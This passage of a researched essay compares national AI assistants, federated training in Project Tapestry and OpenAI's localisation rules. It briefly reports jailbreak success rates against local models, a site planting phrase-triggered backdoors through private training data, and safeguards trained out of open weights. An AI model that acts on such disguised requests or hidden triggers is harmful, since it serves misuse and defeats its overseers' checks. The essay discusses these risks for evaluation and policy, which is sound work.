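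Many of the local models were less safe. The researchers disguised each of ten harmful requests in 75 ways to get past a model's safeguards. These attempts succeeded 15.6% of the time against Llama3-8B and between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time against models from smaller companies with mostly domestic users. The Thai and Nordic models were two to three times as vulnerable as the Llama model they were built on. Further training can evidently weaken a base model's safeguards, and a developer who checks only the quality of a model's Thai won't notice. The study used a single method of attack, so the models might rank differently under other methods.

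These models date from 2024, and South Korea's entries in 2026 are much larger. The government gave up to 25 marks for performance on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif received 11.9 and the four teams averaged 9.48, as 서 reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (2026). Motif's marks are 47.6% of the maximum, close to its index score of 47. If the other teams' marks follow the index in the same way, the three teams that survived the round averaged about 35 on it, 12 points below Motif, which was eliminated. Kan and colleagues say that a ten-point gap on this index has almost always meant a clear step up in ability, so the surviving teams' models were probably a full step behind Motif's, which ranked only tenth in the world.

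The index measures general ability, so it is weak evidence of whether a model understands Korean families or Korean law. The better results for Chinese, French and Emirati models on local questions suggest that domestic development can help with that kind of understanding. But in Re³Culture, regional models came no closer than general ones to matching a community's values.

### Which assistants people use

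South Korea is a good place to look for a successful local assistant because it has capable developers, public money, and people who have long preferred a domestic search portal to Google. The market tracker Mobile Index counted monthly users of AI apps there in October 2026 (최, *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다*, 2026).

| App | Monthly users | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.76 million | up 43.8% |
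| Claude | about 2.1 million | up about fifteenfold |
| A. (SK Telecom) | about 1.07 million | down 42.5% |
| Perplexity | about 0.57 million | down 30.9% |

The figures leave out use through web browsers and understate Google's Gemini, which is also available through the main Google app. Another tracker, WiseApp, counted 24.7 million ChatGPT users in September, according to ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). That is over a third more than Mobile Index counted for the same month. Neither uncertainty is large enough to close the gap between ChatGPT and the local app, A. ChatGPT had more than 17 times as many users, and A. was losing users while the market grew.

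Chinese assistants lead in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their assistants there, so the Chinese market isn't evidence of what people would choose if all assistants were available.

Korean companies, however, reach people mainly by adding AI to existing services, which counts of separate apps miss. This way, they don't have to persuade anyone to install a new app. *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* (Lee, 2026) reports that Naver and Kakao, which owns the messaging service KakaoTalk, are moving away from standalone assistants towards this approach. Naver now has AI in its search and shopping, and Kakao is developing assistants within KakaoTalk. Upstage, one of the three teams left in the government's tournament, plans to reach the public through the portal Daum.

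About 91% of ChatGPT app users in South Korea also used the Naver app in October 2026, and 36.4% of Naver's users also used ChatGPT, according to 정's *韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용* (2026). These figures imply that Naver had about 47 million users, and that about 30 million of them didn't use the ChatGPT app. An industry official said that people use Naver to find current information and other users' reviews, and to check things that ChatGPT can't settle alone. If so, most Korean ChatGPT users also use another source of information, which in Prat's model reduces OpenAI's power over them much more than a rarely used national app would.

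This advantage may not last. The share of Naver users who also use ChatGPT rose from 28.3% to 36.4% during 2026. In July the Google app reached 47.02 million monthly users and overtook Naver for the first time, as Nam (2026) reports in *Google surpasses Naver in monthly active users in Korea for 1st time*.

### How large a quality gap is fatal

Koreans don't quite behave as LeCun expects when he says that "people will just use the best system that's around", which would leave even a slightly worse assistant with no users. ChatGPT has about nine times as many users in Korea as Claude. The difference in quality between the two can't account for a lead of that size, so habit and a famous name must explain some of it. Still, Claude's rapid growth suggests that people will try something new when they hear that it is good.

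In the government's tournament, a panel of 185 ordinary Koreans, chosen to reflect the population by age and sex, tried the four models and gave LG's the highest rating, although Motif's scored at least ten points higher on the index. The users may have valued something that the index doesn't measure. They also knew which company had made each model, according to Kan and colleagues, and nearly everyone in South Korea knows LG.

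It seems more likely that a national assistant fails once users can notice how far behind it is. In the Seoul test, GPT-4o got about 12% of the Korean questions wrong and HyperClovaX about 28%. Someone who asked each model 50 such questions, and could check every answer, would have fairly good evidence that GPT-4o was better. They would have to ask each model about 800 of the Chinese questions to detect GPT-4o's small disadvantage there. (With these numbers of questions, the gap is twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference.) Few people check answers so carefully, so a national assistant that is three or four percentage points behind could probably keep its users if they already had it on their phones. One that makes twice as many mistakes would struggle, especially once people started telling their friends about them.

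The decisive weakness of a national assistant may be in everyday tasks rather than local knowledge. People use assistants for drafting, homework and code far more than for politics, and they are likely to take questions about history or an election to the assistant they already use for other work. A Korean assistant could know Korean history better than ChatGPT and still get few questions about it because it was worse at spreadsheets.

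A popular portal can overcome some of that by showing its assistant to people who came for something else, but then the portal's owner gains the influence. If Naver answered 47 million people's questions at the top of its search page, Koreans would depend less on Californian companies, and Naver would decide what most of the country read first.

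## A shared open model trained by many countries

A country that can't afford to train a base model has to start from somebody else's. LeCun proposes that countries train a base model together and then adapt it separately. According to the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said at the UN in June 2026 that each country or institution would digitise its own cultural material but wouldn't have to hand it over, because participants would exchange only parameters. He expects the resulting model to speak every language and understand every value system, "at least at the basic level".

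### How federated training works

LeCun's method is federated training, in which each participant keeps its data and shares only model parameters. The AI Alliance (2026), which runs Tapestry, gives the example of Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict words while people's messages stay on their phones. A keyboard can involve millions of phones. Tapestry would have at most a few dozen data centres, each with a large body of text, and the AI Alliance calls this version "consortium training". Each round has four steps:

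1. A coordinator sends every site the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. Each site sends back its changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them into a new shared model, and the next round begins.

In the simplest version, a site's share of the average depends on how much text it has. For each parameter,

new value = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × *w*ₖ,

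where *w*ₖ is the parameter's value at site *k* after training, *n*ₖ is the amount of text at that site, and *n* is the total for all sites.

Suppose an Indian site has 300 million words and an Australian site has 100 million, and the model has just two parameters.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model at the start | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Indian copy after training | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Australian copy after training | 1.6 | 2.0 |
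| Average by amount of text | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Average with equal shares | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Australia's text raised the second parameter by 1.0. The shared model moves by only 0.1 if shares depend on the amount of text, but by 0.4 if shares are equal.

A site with 1% of the text can affect what the model learns if the other sites' text doesn't contradict it. If the site moves a parameter all the way to the value that best fits its own text in each round, and the other sites don't change that parameter, the shared model gets about 63% of the way there in 100 rounds. But the small site has almost no effect if the others keep moving the parameter back. Real models spread what they learn over many parameters, but the example suggests that averaging will preserve an obscure fact about Ghana better than a Ghanaian view that most other countries' text contradicts.

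Tapestry builds on DiLoCo, a more elaborate method from 2023. DiLoCo's coordinator uses the average to decide in which direction and how far to move the shared model, rather than simply adopting the average.

### What it keeps private

Federated training lets a national archive take part even if the law forbids sending its records abroad. But the parameters that a site sends back can reveal something about its text. A language model has an input table with a row of numbers for each token. If a site trained on one sentence and sent the result, only the rows for that sentence's tokens would change, so the coordinator could see which words the sentence contained. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed training data from small updates of this kind.

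The AI Alliance argues that its own updates are less risky because each covers hundreds or thousands of training steps, which blend the traces of individual examples. That seems right, but the finished model could still repeat a memorised medical record to a stranger. At a New York event described in the AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM, who helps lead Tapestry's design, named memorisation as one of the hard problems.

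The AI Alliance's technical website for *Project Tapestry* lists two possible protections. With *secure aggregation*, sites add random numbers to their updates that cancel out in the total. India might add 5 to its update and Australia subtract 5, so that the coordinator learns the sum but neither update. If only two sites take part, each can still work out the other's update by subtracting its own from the total. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one document can affect an update and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect.

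Both protections would conflict with other goals of the project. Noise that hides a single document also tends to hide facts that appear in only a few documents, which probably include many of the local facts missing from today's models. Secure aggregation prevents the coordinator from seeing individual updates, but Wampler wants people to review updates and reverse bad ones individually, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026).

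Private data is also hard for other participants to trust. A site could train on propaganda, or on text that teaches the model to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and nobody else could read the text to check. Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models in the United Arab Emirates, said at Tapestry's founding workshop that developers need to be able to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Tapestry asks contributors to describe their data's origin, licence and permitted uses, but this helps only if they answer honestly.

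### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, which has more than 200 member organisations, launched Tapestry in April 2026. The Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) lists only five participants in the first stage: BharatGen, which builds India's national model; Monash University in Australia; Stony Brook University in New York; and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Three more organisations were to join for the next stage: OpenMined, which develops privacy tools; the GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators; and Common Crawl, which collects web pages.

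No government is itself on the list. Vincent Caldeira of the software company Red Hat told FutureCIO (2026) that Japan, India and several others had "manifested their interest".

According to the AI Alliance's launch announcement, representatives from the major contributing organisations will form a board to govern the project, and the Alliance's non-profit research arm will host its models. A country with little money or computing power could be left without a seat on the board. IBM has a prominent role from the start, since both Wampler and the Alliance's chairman, Anthony Annunziata, work there.

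Tapestry's chief architect, Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, calls its main principle "anti-capture", meaning that nobody should be able to take the model away from a participant after a change of business strategy. Each participant therefore keeps its own model, built from the shared base. This protects participants from losing access, but it doesn't prevent a slant in the base.

Vietnam has one of the clearest plans for such a derivative. In June, the AI Alliance announced that Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT want a model that reflects the country's language, culture and industries and belongs to Vietnamese institutions.

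The project plans to train a small base model from scratch and produce its first national derivatives by the end of 2026. Larger runs would follow in the first half of 2027, and a frontier-scale model from that summer if there is enough computing power, data and money. Tapestry intends to start by improving an existing open-weight model, according to the AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group*. That model would still reflect its original developer's choice of training text. Fortier and colleagues had difficulty teaching Llama that time is a sandwich, which suggests that a little further training won't displace much of what the model already contains.

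### The first results

On 1 September 2026, Tapestry completed Milestone Zero, in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. The AI Alliance's press release *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026) calls this "significant progress". The project's own page is more cautious and describes what went wrong.

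With total training held constant, halving the number of merges between sites made the result about a third worse. The summary doesn't give the measure or the size of the models, so the figure may not apply to a large run. But some loss is to be expected, because sites that train separately for longer can find solutions that work well alone but badly when averaged. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters and the right output is 1. One site arrives at 2 and 0.5, and the other at 0.5 and 2. Each gives the right output, but their average, 1.25 and 1.25, gives 1.56. If they had merged earlier, when one site was at 1.25 and 0.8 and the other at 0.8 and 1.25, the output would have been 1.05.

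Unequal computing power caused a different problem. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of Australian updates. In a larger consortium, a well-equipped country could finish with a model that had learned little from poorer ones. If the coordinator made fast sites wait, their expensive chips would stand idle. Milestone Zero limited how long sites would wait, and when one site lost its connection, the others kept training with the last update they had received.

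The most important result for LeCun's argument is that further training on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to values surveys but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The AI Alliance's introduction in the project's code repository had earlier proposed the Inglehart–Welzel map as the measure of cultural alignment. If the project had relied on the map alone, it might have counted the training as a success. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, playing a local role similarly improved models' survey scores but not their priorities in concrete cases.

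A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small effect, and better data or more training might produce a larger one. But nobody in the consortium has yet shown that training on a country's texts makes a model advise people as that country's people would. In June, the AI Alliance reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. After the September result, such reports need to specify whether the model's advice changed or only its survey answers.

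Milestone One, planned for September to November, was to add sites, work on the gap between surveys and behaviour, and turn draft data rules into an agreement that partners could sign. On 5 November, the AI Alliance's blog listed no results from it. In October, India Education Diary's *Monash joins global alliance to advance sovereign and trustworthy AI* (2026) reported Monash's participation in the consortium.

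### How far it has to go

Tapestry's workshop report states that "There is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance." By that standard, the project has hardly begun. One of its first prototypes, the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, uses a tiny model meant for quick tests, and its description states that it offers neither frontier scale nor formal privacy.

Members of the consortium have trained larger models elsewhere. Flower Labs (2025) used federated training to build a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, and in October 2024 it built one with 7 billion. The model SK Telecom entered in South Korea's tournament has about a hundred times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter model. The difference in computation is smaller than the difference in size, because models that large usually use only some of their parameters for each token.

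Larger models also take longer to merge. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 gigabytes and takes about two minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. SK Telecom's model would take about three hours. Compression and faster networks would help, but frequent merging, which worked best in Milestone Zero, becomes harder as the model grows.

The AI Alliance says only organisations with budgets above $200 million can build frontier models in a single centre. Ten countries could do the same with $20 million each, but only if combining their training wasted no computing, since federated training splits the cost of computing without reducing it. Motif built a good model alone for much less, but it was not a frontier model.

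As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. The lag can be greater in languages with little text online, as it was on the medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. A consortium that starts from an open-weight model therefore has to catch up with companies that are still improving their own models.

The shared model's best chance is to train on data that those companies can't get. At the New York event, the AI Alliance cited an estimate that developers could exhaust the stock of public text written by humans, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Archives, company records and recordings of small languages would then become more valuable, and many of their owners might share what a model learns from them but not the material itself.

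More varied data doesn't necessarily make a better model, however. *Decoupled Embeddings for Pre-training (DEPT)* (Iacob, Sani and Lane, 2025) describes negative interference, in which training on one kind of data harms performance on another, as a basic problem in combining different languages and subjects. A Santali contribution might improve the model's Santali but slightly worsen its English. Tapestry's prototype rejects contributions that fall below a quality threshold, so a threshold based mainly on English tests could exclude the material the project exists to collect.

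### Other routes to variety

LeCun told the UN that open platforms are "the only way" to preserve cultural and linguistic diversity and give people a wide choice of assistants. If he means platforms that many countries train together, the Thai and Korean models built on Llama and Qwen are counterexamples, because a single company trained each of those base models.

If he means open models of any kind, he is closer to the truth, but it depends on who wants to build the assistant. Many governments could afford to train a modest closed model, but a newspaper, a church or a trade union usually couldn't. Without an open base, these groups would have to rent a closed model, whose owner can change the terms or end the service. An open base may therefore be the only practical way to get the hundred independent owners in the earlier example, though several national suppliers could exist without one.

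Some kinds of variety don't require training a model. At the New York event, Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined advised developers, "Don't bake work into the model". She wants assistants to query publishers' material when a user asks a question, with the publishers controlling access. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. It could give an existing assistant their current reporting more cheaply than a new base model could, without storing the facts in the model's parameters. The assistant's owner would still choose which newsrooms to consult and how to summarise their reporting.

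Another approach is to give every developer better text to train on, which worked for Maltese. In a pilot project, Common Crawl and Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, found more than 28 million new web pages. Common Crawl offered this kind of experience with language communities when it joined Tapestry (Common Crawl, 2026). However, this approach doesn't disperse power, because OpenAI can use public pages too.

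### Who would control the shared base

LeCun compares AI with the internet, where companies once had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from firms such as Sun Microsystems, until free software on ordinary hardware replaced them. He calls the same outcome inevitable for AI and expects one or two open platforms to dominate.

A base model affects the answers of the assistants built on it, so a bad choice by the developers of a dominant base model would reach far more people than the same choice by one of ten rival developers. Linux, the free operating system that runs most servers, has little effect by contrast on what people read, because it doesn't write the web pages it delivers.

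Simple averaging requires every site's parameters to correspond, so the sites normally have to share one tokenizer vocabulary, which somebody has to choose before training begins. If that vocabulary has few tokens for Santali, every assistant built on the base model will be expensive to use in Santali. Iacob and colleagues' approach separates the embeddings, the part of the model that represents tokens, from the rest, which might let sites keep different vocabularies.

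Participants would also have to agree on whose data to accept, how often to merge and what share each site gets. Tapestry's work group on the base model lists this as an unanswered question: "How are contributions weighted without creating a governance capture vector?" The prototype caps each participant's share. A cap would stop the richest country from dominating, but it wouldn't stop several allied countries from dominating together. If one participant had most of the useful data, the cap would also discard some of it.

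The coordinator may have more power than any participant. In *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026), one central site trains and coordinates, surrounded by tens of other sites. In the capture model, a government could keep an old massacre out of the next generation of two private base models by paying each developer £18 million, or £36 million in total. Suppose instead that there is only one base model, shared by the consortium, and that ten of the sites have text about the massacre. If the coordinator has to accept every contribution that passes a public test, the government must silence all ten sites, at a cost of £180 million, which is more than the £100 million that re-election is worth. But if the coordinator can quietly discard contributions, the government needs to pay only the coordinator, and the cost falls to £18 million.

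A consortium could therefore be either harder or easier to capture than a pair of companies. Wampler's proposals for a versioned history of contributions and open review, borrowed from open-source software, would make it harder to remove material quietly. They would work less well if secure aggregation hid the individual updates. A member government could also object openly to material about its own past, and other members might give way to keep its money and computing power.

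For now, Tapestry would give developers another base model to choose from, alongside Llama, Qwen and others. It would concentrate power only if developers abandoned the alternatives for it. Anyone could still copy the final version and develop it on their own, but training the next generation would be expensive. A second consortium with different members and training text would be a better safeguard than perfect rules for the first.

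### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to an open base model is that its developer can't take it back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a user or repair a safeguard for everyone at once. Once it publishes the parameters, anyone with a copy can keep it indefinitely and train the safeguards away. People may also weaken the safeguards by accident, as apparently happened with the Thai and Nordic versions of Llama. Tapestry's plan leaves much of the safety work to the owners of its derivatives, so the overall risk would depend most on the least careful owner.

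LeCun replied at the UN that warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons are "very widely overstated". He compared restricting access to AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century because rulers wanted to control what people could print, and called this "medieval obscurantism". He considers a ban on open models the greater danger, to both democracy and culture. His confidence comes partly from his low opinion of language models, which he described as good at storing and repeating knowledge but "not very smart".

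The printing comparison is partly right. Officials can use safety as an excuse to control information, and companies that sell closed models profit when the law restricts open ones. The US order against Fable 5 showed that a government can use a closed model's central control to cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

But a book only explains how to do something, and the reader has to do the work. A model that can act as an agent does some of the work itself, for every user who has the computers to run it. LeCun described the models as limited, but he said that they can invent new things in two fields, mathematics and coding. Coding is the skill that matters most for attacks on computer systems, so his low opinion of the models' other abilities offers little reassurance about cyberattacks.

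A better defence of open models is that they trail closed ones. If a model adds little to what criminals can already download or rent, withholding it protects few people. But this defence weakens if Tapestry meets its goal of building a model "more performant than any other", because releasing that model could permanently give everyone new abilities.

Assistants don't need those abilities to act as a check on informational power. They can explain a court judgment in Wolof or report a minister's scandal without being the world's best at finding flaws in software. The consortium could test each version for dangerous skills and publish only those that add little risk, even if that left its assistants somewhat less useful for programming. But Tapestry's board would then have to decide which versions to withhold, which would give it some of the power over access that LeCun wants to take away from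 the companies.

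## One global assistant adapted to each country

A country that can't build a good model could ask the maker of an existing assistant to adapt it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out the company's policy on localisation, which means adapting a global assistant to a country's language, law and customs while its maker keeps control of the model. It argues that few countries can develop a frontier model, and that the rest have more to gain from adapting the best one available.

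Estonia, where OpenAI started adapting ChatGPT to individual countries, shows why this approach is attractive. The AI Alliance estimates that a frontier model costs more than $200 million, or around $145 for each of Estonia's roughly 1.4 million people, and the next generation would require further spending. OpenAI can spread its costs over the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week. An Estonian pupil with an adapted ChatGPT gets a frontier model's mathematics and coding abilities as well as help with the Estonian curriculum.

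Some of the evidence on national models supports OpenAI's approach. GPT-4o beat most of the local models in the Seoul researchers' tests, and the Thai and Nordic models were easier to misuse than the Llama model they came from. Many people already use ChatGPT, so a ministry that adapts it doesn't have to persuade them to switch.

A nurse in Narva may be better off with an excellent assistant from California than with a mediocre one from Tallinn, even if OpenAI is not neutral.

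### What localisation may change

OpenAI doesn't train a new base model for each country, because that would cost too much. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company fine-tunes its existing model, and that small adjustments can make better use of dialect samples already in the training text. This should work well for Gulf Arabic but will do less for Santali, which has little text to draw on and would keep the tokenizer that makes it expensive to process.

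OpenAI sets the limits of localisation in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law forces OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must include a notice of what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to mark anything it adds. These notices would protect users, because a user who sees one knows there is something to look up elsewhere.

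The promises have gaps. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that localisation must not override its binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". It makes the consumer promises only for products that it offers directly to the public. It encourages outside developers, and organisations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions for their members, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. ChatGPT Edu, the version used in Estonian schools, seems to be one of these managed subscriptions. OpenAI replies that people can always use its consumer products instead, which is a fair answer for pupils in Estonia but doesn't help people in countries that block those products.

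It is also hard to separate tone from substance. An Estonian pupil who asks about the Second World War should probably hear more about the occupation of Estonia and less about the Pacific than a pupil in Hawaii would. Both answers could be accurate but emphasise different facts, and following a national curriculum makes such differences unavoidable. OpenAI wants localised assistants to reflect a country's norms and values, but advice on whether a son should leave the family farm is even harder to classify, because it is a matter of neither tone nor fact.

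A company may also break its own rule by accident. Claude's values vary by language, though Anthropic never planned this, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI kept this warning in the October 2026 version.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. One clear advantage of rules for localisation is that outsiders can test whether the assistant follows them.

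### From one pilot to many ministries

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, had brought ChatGPT Edu to more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) reports that the school version responds to pupils with questions, and Estonian scientists helped OpenAI develop it, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. This adaptation goes well beyond translation. The programme's rationale, according to Visak of AI Leap in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, is that private companies will steer AI in Estonia's schools if the country doesn't. The programme works with Google as well as OpenAI.

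*OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's own report on AI in education, gives mixed results from the programme's first year. Of 828 teachers surveyed, 794 used AI for their work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings reported an average of 1.8 hours a week. The learning app for students did worse, scoring 3.07 out of 5 for satisfaction among 182 people. The share who would discourage others from using it was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would recommend it. OpenAI's report doesn't yet include measurements of learning, and the low ratings don't prove that the app fails, since a tool that makes pupils think may annoy them.

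OpenAI has since taken the programme to other countries. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 teachers and other educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each. OpenAI also counts Jordan's assistant Siraj, which more than a million students have tried, among its results. Singapore joined in May and plans to use the technology partly to help pupils learn their mother tongues. Chile signed an agreement in November, mainly for its civil service (OpenAI). In February, OpenAI was working on a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates government, while keeping the global version available to the public there.

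Most of the adapted assistants are for schools and government offices, where OpenAI's promises to consumers may not apply. The published figures mostly describe how many people have access and how much they type. OpenAI warns in its education report that activity and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. They are not evidence of cultural fit either.

### Three ways for one model to express many views

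A localised assistant still has to deal with disagreement inside the country. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to make a single model useful to people with conflicting values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of it. Suppose someone asks whether shops should have to close on Sundays, in a country where 50% of people say no, 35% say yes and 15% would let each town decide.

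| Form | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains the case for a shared day of rest, the case for free choice and the case for local decisions |
| Steerable pluralism | Takes the viewpoint it has instructions to take | As a trade unionist, argues that shop workers need the same day off as their families |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Over 100 separate conversations, says no about 50 times, yes 35 times and "let towns decide" 15 times |

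Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. To find reasonable answers, a developer could survey people, group similar replies and keep those with enough support. A 10% threshold would keep all three opinions about Sunday closing, but raising it to 20% would remove the option of letting towns decide. Too low a threshold creates false balance by treating fringe views as serious. Sorensen and colleagues suggest telling users how much support each view has, although the models of 2024 were bad at this.

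Most localisation is a kind of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural adaptation and personalisation this way. Someone must decide which viewpoints the model may adopt, since few people would want it to speak for a hate group. A broad label also encourages stereotypes. An assistant told to answer "as an Estonian" may produce a caricature that fits neither a Lutheran farmer nor a Russian-speaking programmer.

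Researchers can measure distributional pluralism by comparing how often a model gives each answer with how often the population does. If a model said no to Sunday closing 90% of the time and gave each of the other answers 5% of the time, 40 of every 100 replies would have to change to match the population. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that the usual fine-tuning makes models match populations less closely. Matching a population is useful for trying out a survey, but the advice given to someone like Ji-woo would then depend on chance.

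Overton pluralism looks like the most promising approach for a global assistant because it shows users views they don't hold and may not need a separate model for each community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model, even a small one, to directly produce answers that include such views.

### Learning what people disagree about

A developer can't represent disagreements that its data don't contain. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that people in five countries varied far more in their preferences than leading models did in their answers. They then published a data set, Community Alignment, to give developers data that contain more of these disagreements.

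YouGov recruited nationally representative samples for that study. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as travel questions and writing tasks, and chose between four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers selected one answer at each end of an Inglehart–Welzel scale and one balanced answer. The fourth was Llama's normal reply, which they left out of the main analysis. On the scale from traditional to secular values, a secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Someone who made two traditional choices, one balanced and one secular would average 0.375.

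People's averages centred on the balanced answers, though with the wide spread described earlier. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because they wrote their own answers while the participants chose from a prepared range. But it shows that many people want answers that assistants rarely offer.

Normal training wouldn't reveal those wishes, because people usually choose from at most four answers. Suppose a model gives a traditional answer once in 25 times. The chance that at least one of four independent answers is traditional is then

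1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%,

which matches the average that Zhang and colleagues found. To raise it to 60%, the developer would need about 23 answers per request, far too many for anyone to compare. Making the model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably help.

Their remedy is the request for diverse values described earlier, which reached 60% with only four answers. They call it negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. For survival values, the request raised the figure from 30% to 53%.

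They then trained Llama models to favour particular values, using either ordinary or varied answers. The models trained on ordinary answers expressed the intended value better than the original model in about half of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Those trained on varied answers did so in about 70% to 90%. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a given set of values, but Brazilians might not like the result.

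The final data set contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. An older collection that Zhang and colleagues use as a benchmark has 115 contributors and is only in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so a developer can see where people disagree instead of treating minority views as noise. People also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

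The data set has no contributors from Africa or East Asia, so a company would learn little from it about Senegal or South Korea. Meta released it openly, so developers of local assistants can use it as well as global companies. A university in São Paulo, for example, could use the Brazilian part to fine-tune an open-weight model of its own.

### Who still decides

Adaptation serves users well, which is the first of LeCun's aims, at least in languages with plenty of text. It is unclear how well it preserves cultures. Estonia helped decide how its school assistant teaches, while most countries have less say over the technology their pupils use. But the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics lists the survival of the Estonian language and culture among 12 areas of risk in its analysis of the programme, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru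 peamised riskid hariduses* (2026).

Adaptation fails on the third aim because it doesn't disperse power. OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive. The fixed rules in the Model Spec come first, then system-level instructions, which only OpenAI can give, then those of outside developers, and then those of users. A ministry that builds a service on the model counts as a developer. It can adjust much of the model's behavior, but it can't override the fixed rules or OpenAI's system-level instructions. OpenAI notes that developers may not know a system message exists.

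OpenAI can also rewrite the rules. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and added a principle on social norms. It also removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. The red lines stayed the same and the changes may do no harm, but one company made them for every country where its models operate.

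OpenAI gives a thoughtful reason for restraint. If it trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" (OpenAI). Pluralistic alignment still leaves the company in that role, because someone has to set the threshold for a reasonable view, decide which viewpoints a model may adopt and choose which population it should match. In a global assistant, the company makes those choices or decides who makes them.

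The better a company adapts its assistant, the more power it may gain. In the three-person country used to explain attention share, suppose Ben replaces his newspaper with a very good localised assistant and keeps only his television. He gets better service, but his country loses an independent check. The assistant's attention share rises from 5/12 to 7/12, which in Prat's pessimistic model gives its owner the maximum power of 1.

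An adapted assistant also remains exposed to decisions by the government of the company's home country. The US Commerce Department, whose order shut down Fable 5, supports OpenAI's agreement with Chile through an export programme. If the department ordered OpenAI to withdraw the underlying model, the Chilean services built on that model would stop too.

Defenders of localisation can point out that customers also have some power. AI Leap works with both Google and OpenAI, so it can threaten to switch. OpenAI says it trusts competition to punish developers who restrict users too much. Competition may work for a shopping app, but a pupil doesn't choose the school's assistant, and a ministry that has trained thousands of teachers on one product will find it hard to leave.

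### Audits and contracts

OpenAI's education report advises governments to require independent evaluation that the supplier can't veto. Estonia has made a start with an analysis by the Tartu ethics centre, which the AI Leap foundation commissioned to find risks while the programme is still developing (AI Leap). The University of Tartu is also working with Stanford University, AI Leap and OpenAI to study the programme's effects on learning. That study could show whether pupils learn more, but it isn't an independent audit of OpenAI, because the company is helping to run it. Better learning also wouldn't show that the assistant's answers are unbiased, since pupils can learn well from slanted material.

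To audit OpenAI's rule about tone and substance, an auditor would ask the localised and global versions the same questions, in Estonian and in English, and compare the facts in their answers. This need not cost much. If the global version left out an important fact 5% of the time and the local one 10%, about 220 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference, since the gap would then be twice its standard error. The auditor should use ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise, and repeat the test after every major update.

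Testing answers isn't enough, however. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models make decisions for organisations with different policies. In one area, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. A model can therefore pass a test while applying the wrong values, and this may become clear only when it gets a new kind of question. Auditors would also need to see the system messages, the fine-tuning data and the guidelines for the people who rate answers.

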